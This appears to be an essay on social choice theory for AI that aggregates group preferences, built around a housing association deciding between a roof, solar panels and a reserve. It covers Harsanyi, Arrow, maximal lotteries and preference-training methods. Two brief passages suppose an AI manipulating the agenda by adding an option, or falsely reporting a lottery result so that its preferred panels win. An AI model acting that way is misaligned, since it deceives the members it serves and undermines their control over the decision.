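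A third option would give the AI more information about strength of preference. On any scale, Member 1's gap between the roof and the panels is 60 per cent of the gap between the roof and the reserve. But independence prevents the AI from using the reserve to rank the roof against the panels. So a group that wants to take account of strength must either compare its members' strengths of preference directly or let other options affect how it ranks a pair.

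People often compare one another's gains. The three residents might well agree that a dry ceiling matters more to Member 1 than a slightly larger reserve matters to Member 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* suggests that using rankings alone may be easier to justify in a voting method than in a judgment of what is best for society. The AI still serves the members' vote if they adopt a rule that counts scores, but if it decides for itself how strongly they feel, it acts more like Fickinger and colleagues' robot, which makes the group decision itself.

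### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem, it has three assumptions about lotteries with known probabilities:

- Each member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the member acts as if maximising expected utility.
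- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, W = *a*₁U₁ + … + *a*ₙUₙ + *b*, with positive weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. By the third assumption, the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and it averages the group's as well. The function that takes the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore turns averages into averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

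If an AI's plans for the association under uncertainty satisfy the axioms and never go against a unanimous preference, the AI is in effect adding up the members' utilities with some set of weights, even if nobody chose the weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights in the table above, the roof wins. If Member 2 counts three times as much as the others, the panels win with 19 points. A weight of a million for Member 1 and one for everyone else would also satisfy the theorem, despite being very close to a dictatorship. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much we know about the people concerned. Mongin and Pivato add that the weights may change whenever the members' utilities do. The theorem avoids Arrow's result by covering only one profile at a time, so it gives the association no rule for next year.

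Sen also objected to treating these utilities as measures of strength of preference. The AI could find Member 1's utility for the panels by asking what chance of getting the roof rather than the reserve would be as good as getting the panels for certain. If the answer is 40 per cent, the panels score 0.4 on a scale from 0 for the reserve to 1 for the roof. Someone who felt the same about all three but hated gambling might say 70 per cent. Adding such numbers therefore gives extra support to the second choices of cautious people. Mongin and Pivato accept the logical point but think critics overstate it, because further assumptions could justify treating the numbers as strengths.

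Peter Diamond challenged the second assumption in 1967. If two residents want the only free parking space equally badly, giving it to one of them produces the same total utility as tossing a coin for it, so a group that adds utilities is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as a person, but Sen observed that this assumes the point in dispute. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* sides with Harsanyi, arguing that intuitions about equality are less trustworthy than the axioms and that designers should leave those intuitions out of an AI's utility function. This places a lot of confidence in the axioms, which parents violate when they prefer to toss a coin to decide which child gets the last present.

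### Giving everyone the same range

One way to set the weights is to score each member's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0, place the rest in between, and add up the scores. Economists call this *relative utilitarianism*. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Nobody can count for more by using a bigger scale. But a resident who barely minds which option wins counts as much as one with a leaking ceiling.

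Rescaling also makes the result depend on the list of options. Suppose two members only slightly prefer the roof to the panels:

| | Roof | Panels | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The panels win. Then the bank closes the reserve account, and the AI rescales everyone's scores over the remaining two options. Members 1 and 2 score the roof 1 and the panels 0, Member 3 does the reverse, and the roof wins 2 to 1. With only two options, the rule becomes a majority vote, and a preference that was worth a tenth of a point now counts as a full point. An AI that favoured the panels could reverse the result by adding the reserve, which nobody puts first, to a contest that the roof was going to win.

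Dhillon and Mertens expected this. They argue that if people's preferences between options are our only evidence of how strong those preferences are, then comparing the strength of two people's preferences has to involve other options, so independence must fail.

The association could set everyone's scale once, using a standing list of things that might happen to the building, and keep it when an option drops out. The scale would then no longer depend on this year's list, but it would depend heavily on the standing list. If that list included one disaster that Member 1 dreads and the others don't mind, all of Member 1's preferences about roofs and panels would shrink to almost nothing on the scale.

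The grouping of voters can also change the result. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, gives an example with three voters. The first puts one option at the top, another at the bottom and everything else halfway. The second is indifferent, and the third has the opposite preferences to the first. Their scores cancel out. But if the first two form a district, its combined scores favour the first voter's option. Rescaling stretches those scores to the full range, so the district counts as two people with the first voter's preferences, against one with the opposite preferences. An AI that summarised each household before combining the households could do this by accident. Mori proves that, with at least three options, no rule for expected-utility preferences can respect unanimity, treat people alike, treat options alike and always be immune to such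 grouping. The proof assumes that we can't compare people's utilities. If we could measure them in a common unit, the AI could add up the households in any order without changing the result.

### The dispute over extrapolated values

The forum debate about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was largely about this missing unit. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, argued that neuroscience had supplied one. He wrote that the brain encodes preferences as numbers whose natural unit is nerve impulses per second.

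Wei Dai replied that modern economists mostly use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already. These represent each person's preferences by an infinite family of equivalent functions, and there is no natural way to combine two people's families. Dai thought that even if a brain used one function from the family, it would be morally indefensible to use that function to add up people's utilities. A faster firing rate does seem a poor reason to give someone more say over the future. Another commenter, roystgnr, asked what would happen if people could modify themselves to multiply their own utilities by 100. They would make the same choices but have far more influence on everyone else's.

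Two years later, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* cited a theorem from Schmeidler and Kalai's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977). The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's impossibility result would still hold if individual and social preferences were represented by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai proved this for continuous rules, whose results don't jump when people's utilities change slightly, and showed that the conjecture fails without continuity.

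The post concluded that any AI using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory would face the impossibility, because the theory has a continuity axiom. But that axiom concerns one person's preferences between lotteries, while Schmeidler and Kalai's continuity condition concerns the rule for combining people's preferences. Both halves of the 1977 result use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so those utilities alone can't cause the impossibility.

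In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if an AI added everyone's utility functions and ignored scaling. A commenter called Nisan explained that the theorem assumes we know each person's utility function except for its unit and zero point. We then have to pick a scale for each person, and any continuous way of doing so can give a different answer when we leave out some options, as in the vote that changed when the reserve account closed. Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that the theorem doesn't cover Yudkowsky's proposal, because the proposal assumes that each person has one true utility function. It faces a different problem, "utility monsters", people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Yuan also criticised the theorem's definition of continuity, which treats complete indifference as far from every other preference, however mild.

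Yudkowsky doubted that independence was worth keeping. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on bringing about or preventing outcomes. If an outcome is removed from the list, anyone who was paying to prevent it has more to spend on the others, and Yudkowsky thought the result should be allowed to change. This is also a reasonable defence of relative utilitarianism's behaviour, as long as nobody can pad the list with extra options. After the exchange, Arrow's theorem looked much less like an obstacle to the proposal, but Wei Dai's question about how to weigh one person's utility against another's remained unanswered.

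### Grades instead of numbers

The members could also grade the options in ordinary words. Here are grades that match the three cyclic rankings:

| | Roof | Panels | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Member 2 | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Member 3 | Acceptable | Terrible | Good |
| Middle grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

Ranking the options by their middle grade puts the panels first and leaves the other two tied. With an odd number of voters, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. It can't produce a cycle, because grades come in a fixed order. Whether the panels rank above the roof depends only on the grades for those two options. Nobody has to measure utility, because the rule depends on "good" being better than "acceptable" but not on how much better.

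Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that grading escapes Arrow's theorem in this way and developed a more refined version called majority judgment. Arrow came to a similar view late in life, saying in a 2012 interview that letting voters call options good or bad was a possibility his theorem didn't include, and that it changes the nature of voting.

Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a common language of grades. Suppose Member 1 feels exactly the same about the options but grades more strictly, calling the roof good, the panels poor and the reserve terrible. The panels' middle grade falls to poor, and they drop from first place to last. Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if people's standards for awarding grades may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. So grades also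 require a comparison between people, though a weaker one than a shared unit of utility. Three neighbours who have filled in the same forms for years may have similar enough standards. People from forty countries who rate a chatbot's answers probably don't, unless the developers first have them all grade the same sample answers and correct for the differences.

### Members who exaggerate

Members 1 and 2 could reverse the panels' 2.8 to 2.0 win by exaggerating their preference for the roof. If both score the panels 0.01 instead of 0.9, the roof wins by 2.0 to 1.02. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can also gain by lying about their rankings, but here the two members don't have to change the order of their preferences. If everybody exaggerates like this, the scores show little more than each member's first choice.

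Ranking options by their middle grade reduces the problem. Member 2 already grades the panels above the middle, so raising that grade wouldn't help them. But Member 1 could grade the panels terrible, which would drop them to last place and leave the roof tied for first.

Charging members for influence, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does, works better. Suppose the choice is between the roof and the panels. The roof is worth 300 euros more to Member 1 and 200 more to Member 3, while the panels are worth 700 more to Member 2. The panels win, and Member 2 pays 500, the combined loss of the other two. Member 2 would still pay 500 after claiming 7,000. If the panels were really worth only 400 more to Member 2, claiming 700 would mean paying 500 for a gain of 400. The payments have to go outside the association, because otherwise members could profit by raising one another's payments. Because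 preferences are measured in euros, a rich member's mild preference can outweigh a poor member's strong one.

An AI that guesses how strongly people feel from their messages has no such protection. Once the residents know that it looks for distress, they have a reason to sound distressed. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter gwern compared the incentive to become a utility monster to the incentive to stuff a ballot box.

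### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. The residents may disagree about how hard the next winter will be, and that disagreement is enough to create a separate impossibility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved one version in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. Mongin and Pivato state the 1995 version for two people who have different utility functions but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. If the two people and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects the pair's unanimous preferences, the two people must hold identical beliefs.

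Respecting unanimity again makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. In that sum, what happens to a member in a harsh winter counts in proportion to how likely that member thinks a harsh winter is. A member who expects a harsh winter therefore gets more weight in a harsh winter than in a mild one. But a group with a single utility function has to weigh its members the same way in both, which it can do only if their beliefs match or it ignores one of the members.

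Suppose a supplier offers Members 1 and 2 a new way to split their heating bills. Member 3 isn't affected. The table adapts an example from Mongin and Pivato:

| | Mild winter | Harsh winter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, according to Member 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Probability, according to Member 2 | 40% | 60% |
| Member 1's gain | 200 euros | −250 euros |
| Member 2's gain | −250 euros | 200 euros |

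Each of the two expects to gain 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 250 = 20 euros, so both vote in favour. But together they will lose 50 euros in either kind of winter. An AI that obeys unanimous votes would sign the contract, while one that adds up their gains and losses in each kind of winter would refuse.

Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind shouldn't bind a society, because people share a conclusion but not their reasons for it. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. But an AI that serves a vote would be assuming a lot of authority if it overruled a unanimous vote. It would do better to point out to Members 1 and 2 that they are betting against each other, and then let them vote again.

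Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should respect unanimity only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group then adds its members' utilities and averages their beliefs. Mongin and Pivato show how this can fail when people know different things. Suppose a roof leak comes from the chimney (49 per cent), the gutter (2 per cent) or the skylight (49 per cent). Member 1 inspects the skylight and rules it out, which leaves the chimney at 96 per cent and the gutter at 4. Member 2 rules out the chimney, which leaves the skylight at 96 and the gutter at 4. Both now think there is a 96 per cent chance that repairing the chimney and the skylight would stop the leak, so they vote for it unanimously. But together they have ruled out both, so the leak must come from the gutter. An AI that averaged their beliefs would still put the gutter at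 4 per cent. It would find the leak if it asked the members for their reasons.

The AI could also take only the members' utilities for final outcomes and supply the probabilities itself. Critics reply that what counts as a final outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A repaired roof, for example, is a gamble on how long the repair will last, and a more detailed description might reverse the AI's choice.

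Allowing for vaguer beliefs doesn't solve the problem either. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets each person consider many probability distributions, some more plausible than others. A planner who respects unanimity still has to ignore somebody unless at least one distribution is most plausible to everyone. Even slight differences in belief can cause this.

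### What comparisons reveal about strength

If people in preference training always picked the answer they liked better, the data would not show how strongly they preferred it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make fewer when the difference is larger, so how often they choose an answer is evidence of how strongly they prefer it.

Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons don't determine total utility, because populations with different totals can produce the same comparisons, even with only two answers. If everyone is indifferent, each answer wins half the time. Each also wins half the time if a quarter of people choose the first answer in 95 per cent of cases and the rest choose it in 35 per cent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group's preference for the first answer is nearly five times as strong as the second group's preference for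 the other (2.94 against 0.62). The second group is only three times as large, so the first answer has the higher total utility.

A rule that can't find the best policy might still find a fairly good one. *Distortion* measures how badly the rule can do. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. For any utilities that fit the comparisons, we can divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility the rule's policy achieves. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, the best policy would have given people three times the average utility.

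Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how distortion depends on η, a number for how reliably people choose. A person picks *y* over *z* with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry training. An example with η = 20 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are a thousand possible answers:

- One special answer is worth 1 to a tenth of people and nothing to the others.
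- Each of the remaining answers is worth nothing to that tenth and about 0.011 to everyone else.

When people compare the special answer with any other, the enthusiastic tenth almost always choose it and everyone else chooses it about 44 per cent of the time, which comes to 50 per cent overall. All the other comparisons split evenly too. No rule can identify the special answer from this data, although it gives people an average utility of 0.1 and each of the other answers gives about 0.01. Choosing at random would also nearly always miss it, so the distortion is close to 10, or half of η.

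Halpern and colleagues report that when each person contributes one comparison and η is large, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2. For Bradley–Terry training, which follows the Borda count, they report a worst case of at least about η and at most of the order of η² when nothing holds the model near its starting point. They also report that a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin, achieves η/2, the best possible.

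More reliable choices make the worst case worse because they reveal less about how much people care. When people often make mistakes, someone who cares a lot chooses noticeably more consistently than someone who cares a little, but when mistakes are rare, each gives the same answer nearly every time.

These results also depend on comparing people's utilities in a common unit, which Arrow thought meaningless. The unit comes from an assumption about errors. The model uses the same η for everyone, so it treats people who choose more consistently as if they care more. It would assign different utilities to a decisive person and a hesitant one whose feelings were equally strong. Distortion describes the worst case, so ordinary raters may lose much less than the formulas allow.

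Asking each person for slightly more than one comparison can reveal how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first. With one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposite preferences. A second comparison separates the two cases, because two choices by the same person would agree about half the time if people were guessing and nearly always if they felt strongly. Halpern and colleagues describe work proving that, for certain models of preference, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people of each type there are. Developers could then optimise for fairness or any other goal.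 Asking people to pick the best of three answers has a similar benefit under suitable assumptions.

The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel, since close decisions tend to be slow. But a resident who answers slowly might just be at work, and one who knew about the timing could answer quickly on purpose. The association's AI has an advantage over most developers here because it deals with the same three people year after year and can ask each of them many questions.

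### Measuring by share instead of strength

Some methods avoid comparing utilities between people. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider an AI that follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, on behalf of people with different goals. Each policy corresponds to a point in a geometric shape, and the point's coordinates give how often the AI would take each action in each situation. Instead of a policy's place in someone's ranking, they use the proportion of all possible policies that the person likes less, measured as a share of the shape's volume. This proportion stays the same if all of that person's utilities are multiplied by 100.

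Suppose the association's AI will divide its spending among the roof, the panels and the reserve over many years. The possible divisions form a triangle, and an equal split is the point at its centre. If each member's utility is proportional to the amounts spent, every member prefers the equal split to between 44 and 56 per cent of the divisions in the triangle, however strongly they feel. Alamdari and colleagues show that measuring shares in this way makes methods such as approval voting and the Borda count practical, even though there are infinitely many policies.

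The shares still depend on which policies are possible. If the AI adds the more expensive solar quote as a fourth way to spend the money, the triangle becomes a pyramid, and many more of the possible divisions put a large amount into panels. This changes everyone's percentages, even though nobody feels differently about the roof.

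## Choosing by lottery

In the association's original cycle (ABC, BCA, CAB), every rule that uses only the rankings and treats all members equally and all options equally ends in a three-way tie. Drawing lots is an obvious way to break the tie. A voting rule can also use chance when there is no tie, in which case some of the impossibility results no longer apply.

### Drawing one member

The simplest rule of this kind is *random dictatorship*. Each member submits a ranking, the AI draws one member at random, and the association adopts that member's ranking. In the cycle, each option has a one-in-three chance of coming first.

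Arrow's theorem leaves a group with only dictatorships, and this rule picks one of them by lot. Despite the rule's name, nobody is a dictator before the draw. The result is always an ordering because it is one member's ranking, so the AI has a second choice if it can't find a roofer. The result never contradicts a unanimous preference. Independence also holds if we apply it to probabilities, because the chance that the roof ranks above the panels is the share of members who rank it there, whatever they think of the reserve.

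Random dictatorship also gives members no reason to lie about their rankings. A member's ranking matters only if the AI draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome, so a false ranking can't help. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) states a theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 about rules that turn strict rankings into a lottery, treat voters alike, and allow any option to win. With three or more options, random dictatorship with equal chances is the only such rule under which lying can never raise a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind the ranking.

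The philosophical case for drawing a vote is that it is fairer to permanent minorities. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) discusses *lottery voting*, in which people vote for their favourite option and one randomly drawn vote decides. Suppose the association's three owners and two tenants disagree about everything. Under majority rule the tenants never win, so their votes have no influence. Tossing a coin over each decision would let them win half the time, which is too often for two people out of five. Drawing a vote gives them a 40 per cent chance each time. It also gives the tenants a reason to keep arguing, because winning over one owner would raise their chance to 60 per cent.

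Saunders recommends the method for conflicts of interest in which the same people would otherwise always lose and no option is terrible. The three residents with the cyclic rankings don't have a permanent minority, since any two of them form a majority on some pair of options. In a large group, the draw will also occasionally pick an extremist's vote. Saunders suggests letting courts remove unjust options, or requiring an option to have perhaps 10 per cent of the vote before it can win. But a threshold brings back strategic voting, because people whose favourite will probably miss it do better to vote for another option.

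Random dictatorship also excludes compromises that are nobody's first choice. Suppose the AI adds a fourth option, splitting the money between a roof patch, a few panels and a small reserve, and each member ranks it second, behind their own favourite. The split beats each of the other options 2–1, but random dictatorship never chooses it. Saunders grants that people with a chance of getting everything have less reason to settle for half. Even a majority's favourite can lose, since a roof ranked first by three out of five voters is still rejected 40 per cent of the time.

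### One model in place of many dictators

In 2026 *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* applied random dictatorship to models that make a long series of choices between two options. A developer could train a separate model for each person and draw one at random for each question. The paper proves that if people's utilities are linear in some fixed list of features, a single model can give each person the same average utility as the draw, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

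This works because the single model also chooses with some randomness. Over all the questions it will face, its choices have an average effect on each feature, such as how often the younger patient gets a kidney. Any mixture of two possible sets of average effects is also possible, so one model can produce the average of the effects that everyone's ideal models would have. The guarantee holds only for the average over many questions.

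Ordinary preference training can accidentally come close to such a lottery. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its fitted scores predict, on questions like those in its training data. On average, this has the same effect as drawing one of the raters at random for each question and copying that person's choice. Developers usually then train the model to give high-scoring answers, which favours the winner of the Borda count instead.

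In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. If a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose, the draw nearly always picks someone with the mild preference. The paper found no such pattern in four real datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers), where the strategyproof model lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. When people's choices were highly consistent, the model also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods. Still, some people in the chatbot data would have been better off if the model had chosen between the answers by tossing a coin.

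### Maximal lotteries

A different kind of lottery always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose the association has twelve members. Four rank the roof (A) first, the panels (B) second and the reserve (C) third, three rank them BCA, and five rank them CAB. The roof beats the panels 9–3, a majority margin of 1/2. The panels beat the reserve 7–5, a margin of 1/6, and the reserve beats the roof 8–4, a margin of 1/3.

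In a hypothetical game, two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option loses the head-to-head vote pays the other the majority margin in euros. The table shows what the first player gains.

| First player names | Second names roof | Second names panels | Second names reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 0 | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| Panels | −1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Reserve | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |

The game is *zero-sum*, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices. The safe approach is to choose at random, with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* for the roof, the panels and the reserve, so that no reply gives the opponent an advantage. That requires:

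- *c*/3 − *b*/2 = 0 if the opponent names the roof
- *a*/2 − *c*/6 = 0 if the opponent names the panels
- *b*/6 − *a*/3 = 0 if the opponent names the reserve

So *b* is twice *a*, and *c* is three times *a*. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the roof gets 1/6, the panels 1/3 and the reserve 1/2.

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. If we draw one option from it, another from any rival lottery, and one voter at random, that voter is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a lottery always exists. It is unique when the number of voters is odd and each voter ranks the options without ties.

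In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. The three residents' cycle has a margin of 1/3 at every step, so each option gets a third. Random dictatorship gives the same answer there, but the two rules differ once Member 2 moves the roof above the reserve, which makes the roof a Condorcet winner. A player who names the roof can't lose the game, so the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1 and the AI doesn't need to draw. The split would win outright for the same reason.

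Adding worse copies of an option to the list doesn't help either. Every voter prefers the original solar quote to the more expensive one, which does no better than the original against any other option, so adding the more expensive quote to the cycle leaves the lottery unchanged.

Unlike random dictatorship, maximal lotteries can reward dishonest voting. Suppose one of the twelve members changes their mind from BCA to ABC. The majority margins become 2/3 for the roof over the panels and 1/6 for each of the other two steps in the cycle. The roof's probability stays at 1/6, although this member has moved it from last place to first. The probability of the reserve, now the member's last choice, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the panels' probability falls by the same amount. The member would have done better by submitting the old ranking.

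Brandt and colleagues prove that any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner sometimes rewards a lie if there are at least four options and the number of voters is odd and at least five. This holds even if we count a lie as successful only when the new lottery is more likely than the old one to give the liar the better result.

With three options and no tied majorities, a rule passes the test if it chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise gives each option a one-in-three chance. The association could use this rule, but the test is lenient. In the original cycle, suppose Member 2 values the panels at 5, the reserve at 4 and the roof at 0, so that an equal draw is worth 3 on average. Member 2 can make the reserve the Condorcet winner by falsely ranking it above the panels, and so get 4 for certain. The rule still passes because the equal draw is as likely to produce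 something Member 2 likes more than the reserve as something Member 2 likes less.

### What the escape from Arrow assumes

Maximal lotteries also offer a way around Arrow's theorem. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt 2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2020) lets a group compare every possible lottery over its options, not just the options themselves, and shows that a rule can then respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence and treat everyone alike. With five or more options, exactly one rule does so. It prefers one lottery to another if the first has a positive expected majority margin over the second, so its top choices are the maximal lotteries.

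The rule does not produce the ordering Arrow requires. It agrees with majority voting between plain options, so the association's preferences still form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt instead require preferences to be *continuous*, so that tiny changes in the probabilities don't reverse a strict preference, and *convex*, so that anyone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. They add a more technical symmetry condition. These requirements guarantee that the group ranks at least one lottery no lower than any other, and that this lottery stays acceptable if some unused options drop out.

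The result also makes a demanding assumption about individuals. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with four or more options, a rule can meet their conditions for a wide range of preferences only if everyone compares lotteries by imagining a separate draw from each. Each person must prefer the lottery more likely to produce the better of the two outcomes, regardless of how much better it is. If Member 1 ranks the roof first, the panels second and bankruptcy last, then Member 1 must prefer a 51 per cent chance of the roof and a 49 per cent chance of bankruptcy to the panels for certain.

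Comparing lotteries like this can even give one person cyclic preferences. Suppose Member 1 ranks the four options ABCD, where D is the account with a fee, and considers three prospects:

- the free account for certain
- a 40 per cent chance of the roof and a 60 per cent chance of the fee-charging account
- a 60 per cent chance of the panels and a 40 per cent chance of the fee-charging account

The free account, which is certain, gives a better result than the roof gamble 60 per cent of the time. The roof gamble gives a better result than the panels gamble 40 per cent of the time and a worse one 36 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both produce the account with the fee. But the panels gamble gives a better result than the free account 60 per cent of the time.

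Brandl and Brandt don't regard this as irrational. They cite experiments in which people compared gambles in roughly this way, and argue that choosing well requires a best available lottery, not a ranking of them all. They reply to the money pump argument that its victim sees only two options at a time, and that someone who could choose any mixture from the start would pick the best one and refuse later swaps.

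If people maximise expected utility instead, Arrow's impossibility returns unless each person only sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In that case, approval voting works, which counts how many people accept each option. Alignment researchers usually model people as expected-utility maximisers, and an AI that models its members this way can't cite the 2020 theorem as a general solution to Arrow's problem.

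A group could also divide money in proportion to the lottery's probabilities, without drawing lots. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates have cyclic preferences over national budgets, and the rule mixes three of the proposals in the proportions 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Dividing the money would suit the association less well, because a third of a roof repair may be useless, and the theorem doesn't allow for preferences of that kind.

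### Training a model to win comparisons

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which can represent cycles because it replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. The developers then train a language model so that people prefer its answers to the strongest rival's as often as possible. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

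This is the naming game with every possible answer as an option and a language model's probabilities as a player's strategy. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution is a maximal lottery over answers if people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random. Halpern and colleagues emphasise that the method never reduces disagreement to a single score, and it has the same strong worst-case welfare bound as maximal lotteries.

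To test the idea, Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2b, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each of 2,048 comparisons, a program drew two colours and one person from a simulated population, and recorded which colour that person ranked higher. The researchers trained one copy of the model in the standard way, using another copy as the reward model. They trained a third by self-play, a relative of Nash learning in which the model's answers compete against one another.

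| Population | Standard training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| The same people without green | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Three people in a cycle | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first population has the same preferences as the three owners and two tenants who voted on the roof and two solar quotes. Blue stands for the roof, red for the original solar quote and green for the more expensive one. Adding green changes the winner under standard training, as adding the more expensive quote did under the Borda count, but it doesn't affect self-play. In the cycle, standard training happened to settle on green in the reported run, although green had no more support than the other colours.

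These results confirm that the training methods work as the theory predicts when there are three one-word answers and plenty of data. They don't show whether people would like the outcome. In practice there are millions of possible answers, and the preference model has to estimate how people would compare most of them. Liu and colleagues found that one answer seldom beats all the others when a few people judge many answers, so a model trained this way might often mix several answers even if the wider public has a clear favourite.

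A user might also find the mixture odd, because someone who asks the same question twice could get two incompatible answers, even when the model gives each with the correct probability. This does little harm on a matter of taste, but on a medical question it would be better to give one answer that describes the disagreement. Developers can make sure that such an answer is among the answers that people compare.

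### After the draw

Suppose the three members draw lots and the roof wins. Members 2 and 3 could still win a vote to switch to the reserve, and two members could overturn any other result in the same way. The maximal lottery guaranteed only that no alternative had a majority advantage over it before the draw, so Brandl and Brandt's reply to the money pump fails once the AI announces the winner. If the members can vote again, the cycle can start from whichever option was drawn.

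They therefore have to agree in advance to accept the result. Saunders suggests setting a protected period during which nobody can reopen the decision, and holding a separate vote on its length at the same time as the main vote. Since nobody yet knows who will win, each member has to weigh the risk of being stuck with a bad result against the wish to protect a good one. For a roof repair, the period would have to last at least until the roofer finishes.

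The residents also have to trust the draw. An AI that wanted panels could falsely report that they had won, and a single result would give nobody reason to suspect it. It would be safer for the AI to publish the probabilities first and then use a source of chance it doesn't control, such as a die that the residents roll themselves.

Repetition makes lotteries fairer, at least for decisions of similar importance. If the association held the draw every year for spending on the garden, each member would probably win about a third of the time. The roof is a single large decision, so the losers can't expect a similar one to make up for it. Luck may not even out over several decisions either. Two tenants with a 40 per cent chance each time have about an 8 per cent chance of losing five times in a row. Saunders considers taking turns instead, but expects people to manipulate the agenda so that important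 decisions fall on their own turn.

Separate draws can also produce contradictory instructions. In the earlier example, majorities voted for funding a boiler, for funding a bicycle shed and against funding both. If the AI drew a member separately for each motion, with equal chances, the three results would contradict each other 48 per cent of the time. If it drew one member and followed all of that member's answers, the results would never conflict. Saunders makes a similar point about policies that are useless without each other, and recommends a single vote on the whole package. Whoever designs the draw therefore has to decide which questions belong together, and this again gives them some control over the agenda.

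### When everyone would rather draw lots

Maximal lotteries depend only on rankings, so they can't distinguish a good compromise from a poor one. The researcher Scott Garrabrant illustrates this with three people who must either elect one of themselves as leader or accept anarchy. Each would most like to lead, but prefers anarchy to being led by either of the others. Anarchy is therefore the Condorcet winner, even if it is almost as bad as being led by someone else.

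The association faces the same problem with its plan to split the money. Suppose each member values their favourite project at 1, the other two at 0, and the split at only 0.1, because a patch, a few panels and a small reserve accomplish very little. An equal draw among the three full projects has an expected utility of 1/3 for every member, so all three members would prefer it to the split. The maximal lottery still gives the split probability 1. That would be the right choice if each member valued the split at 0.9, but their rankings would be the same in both cases.

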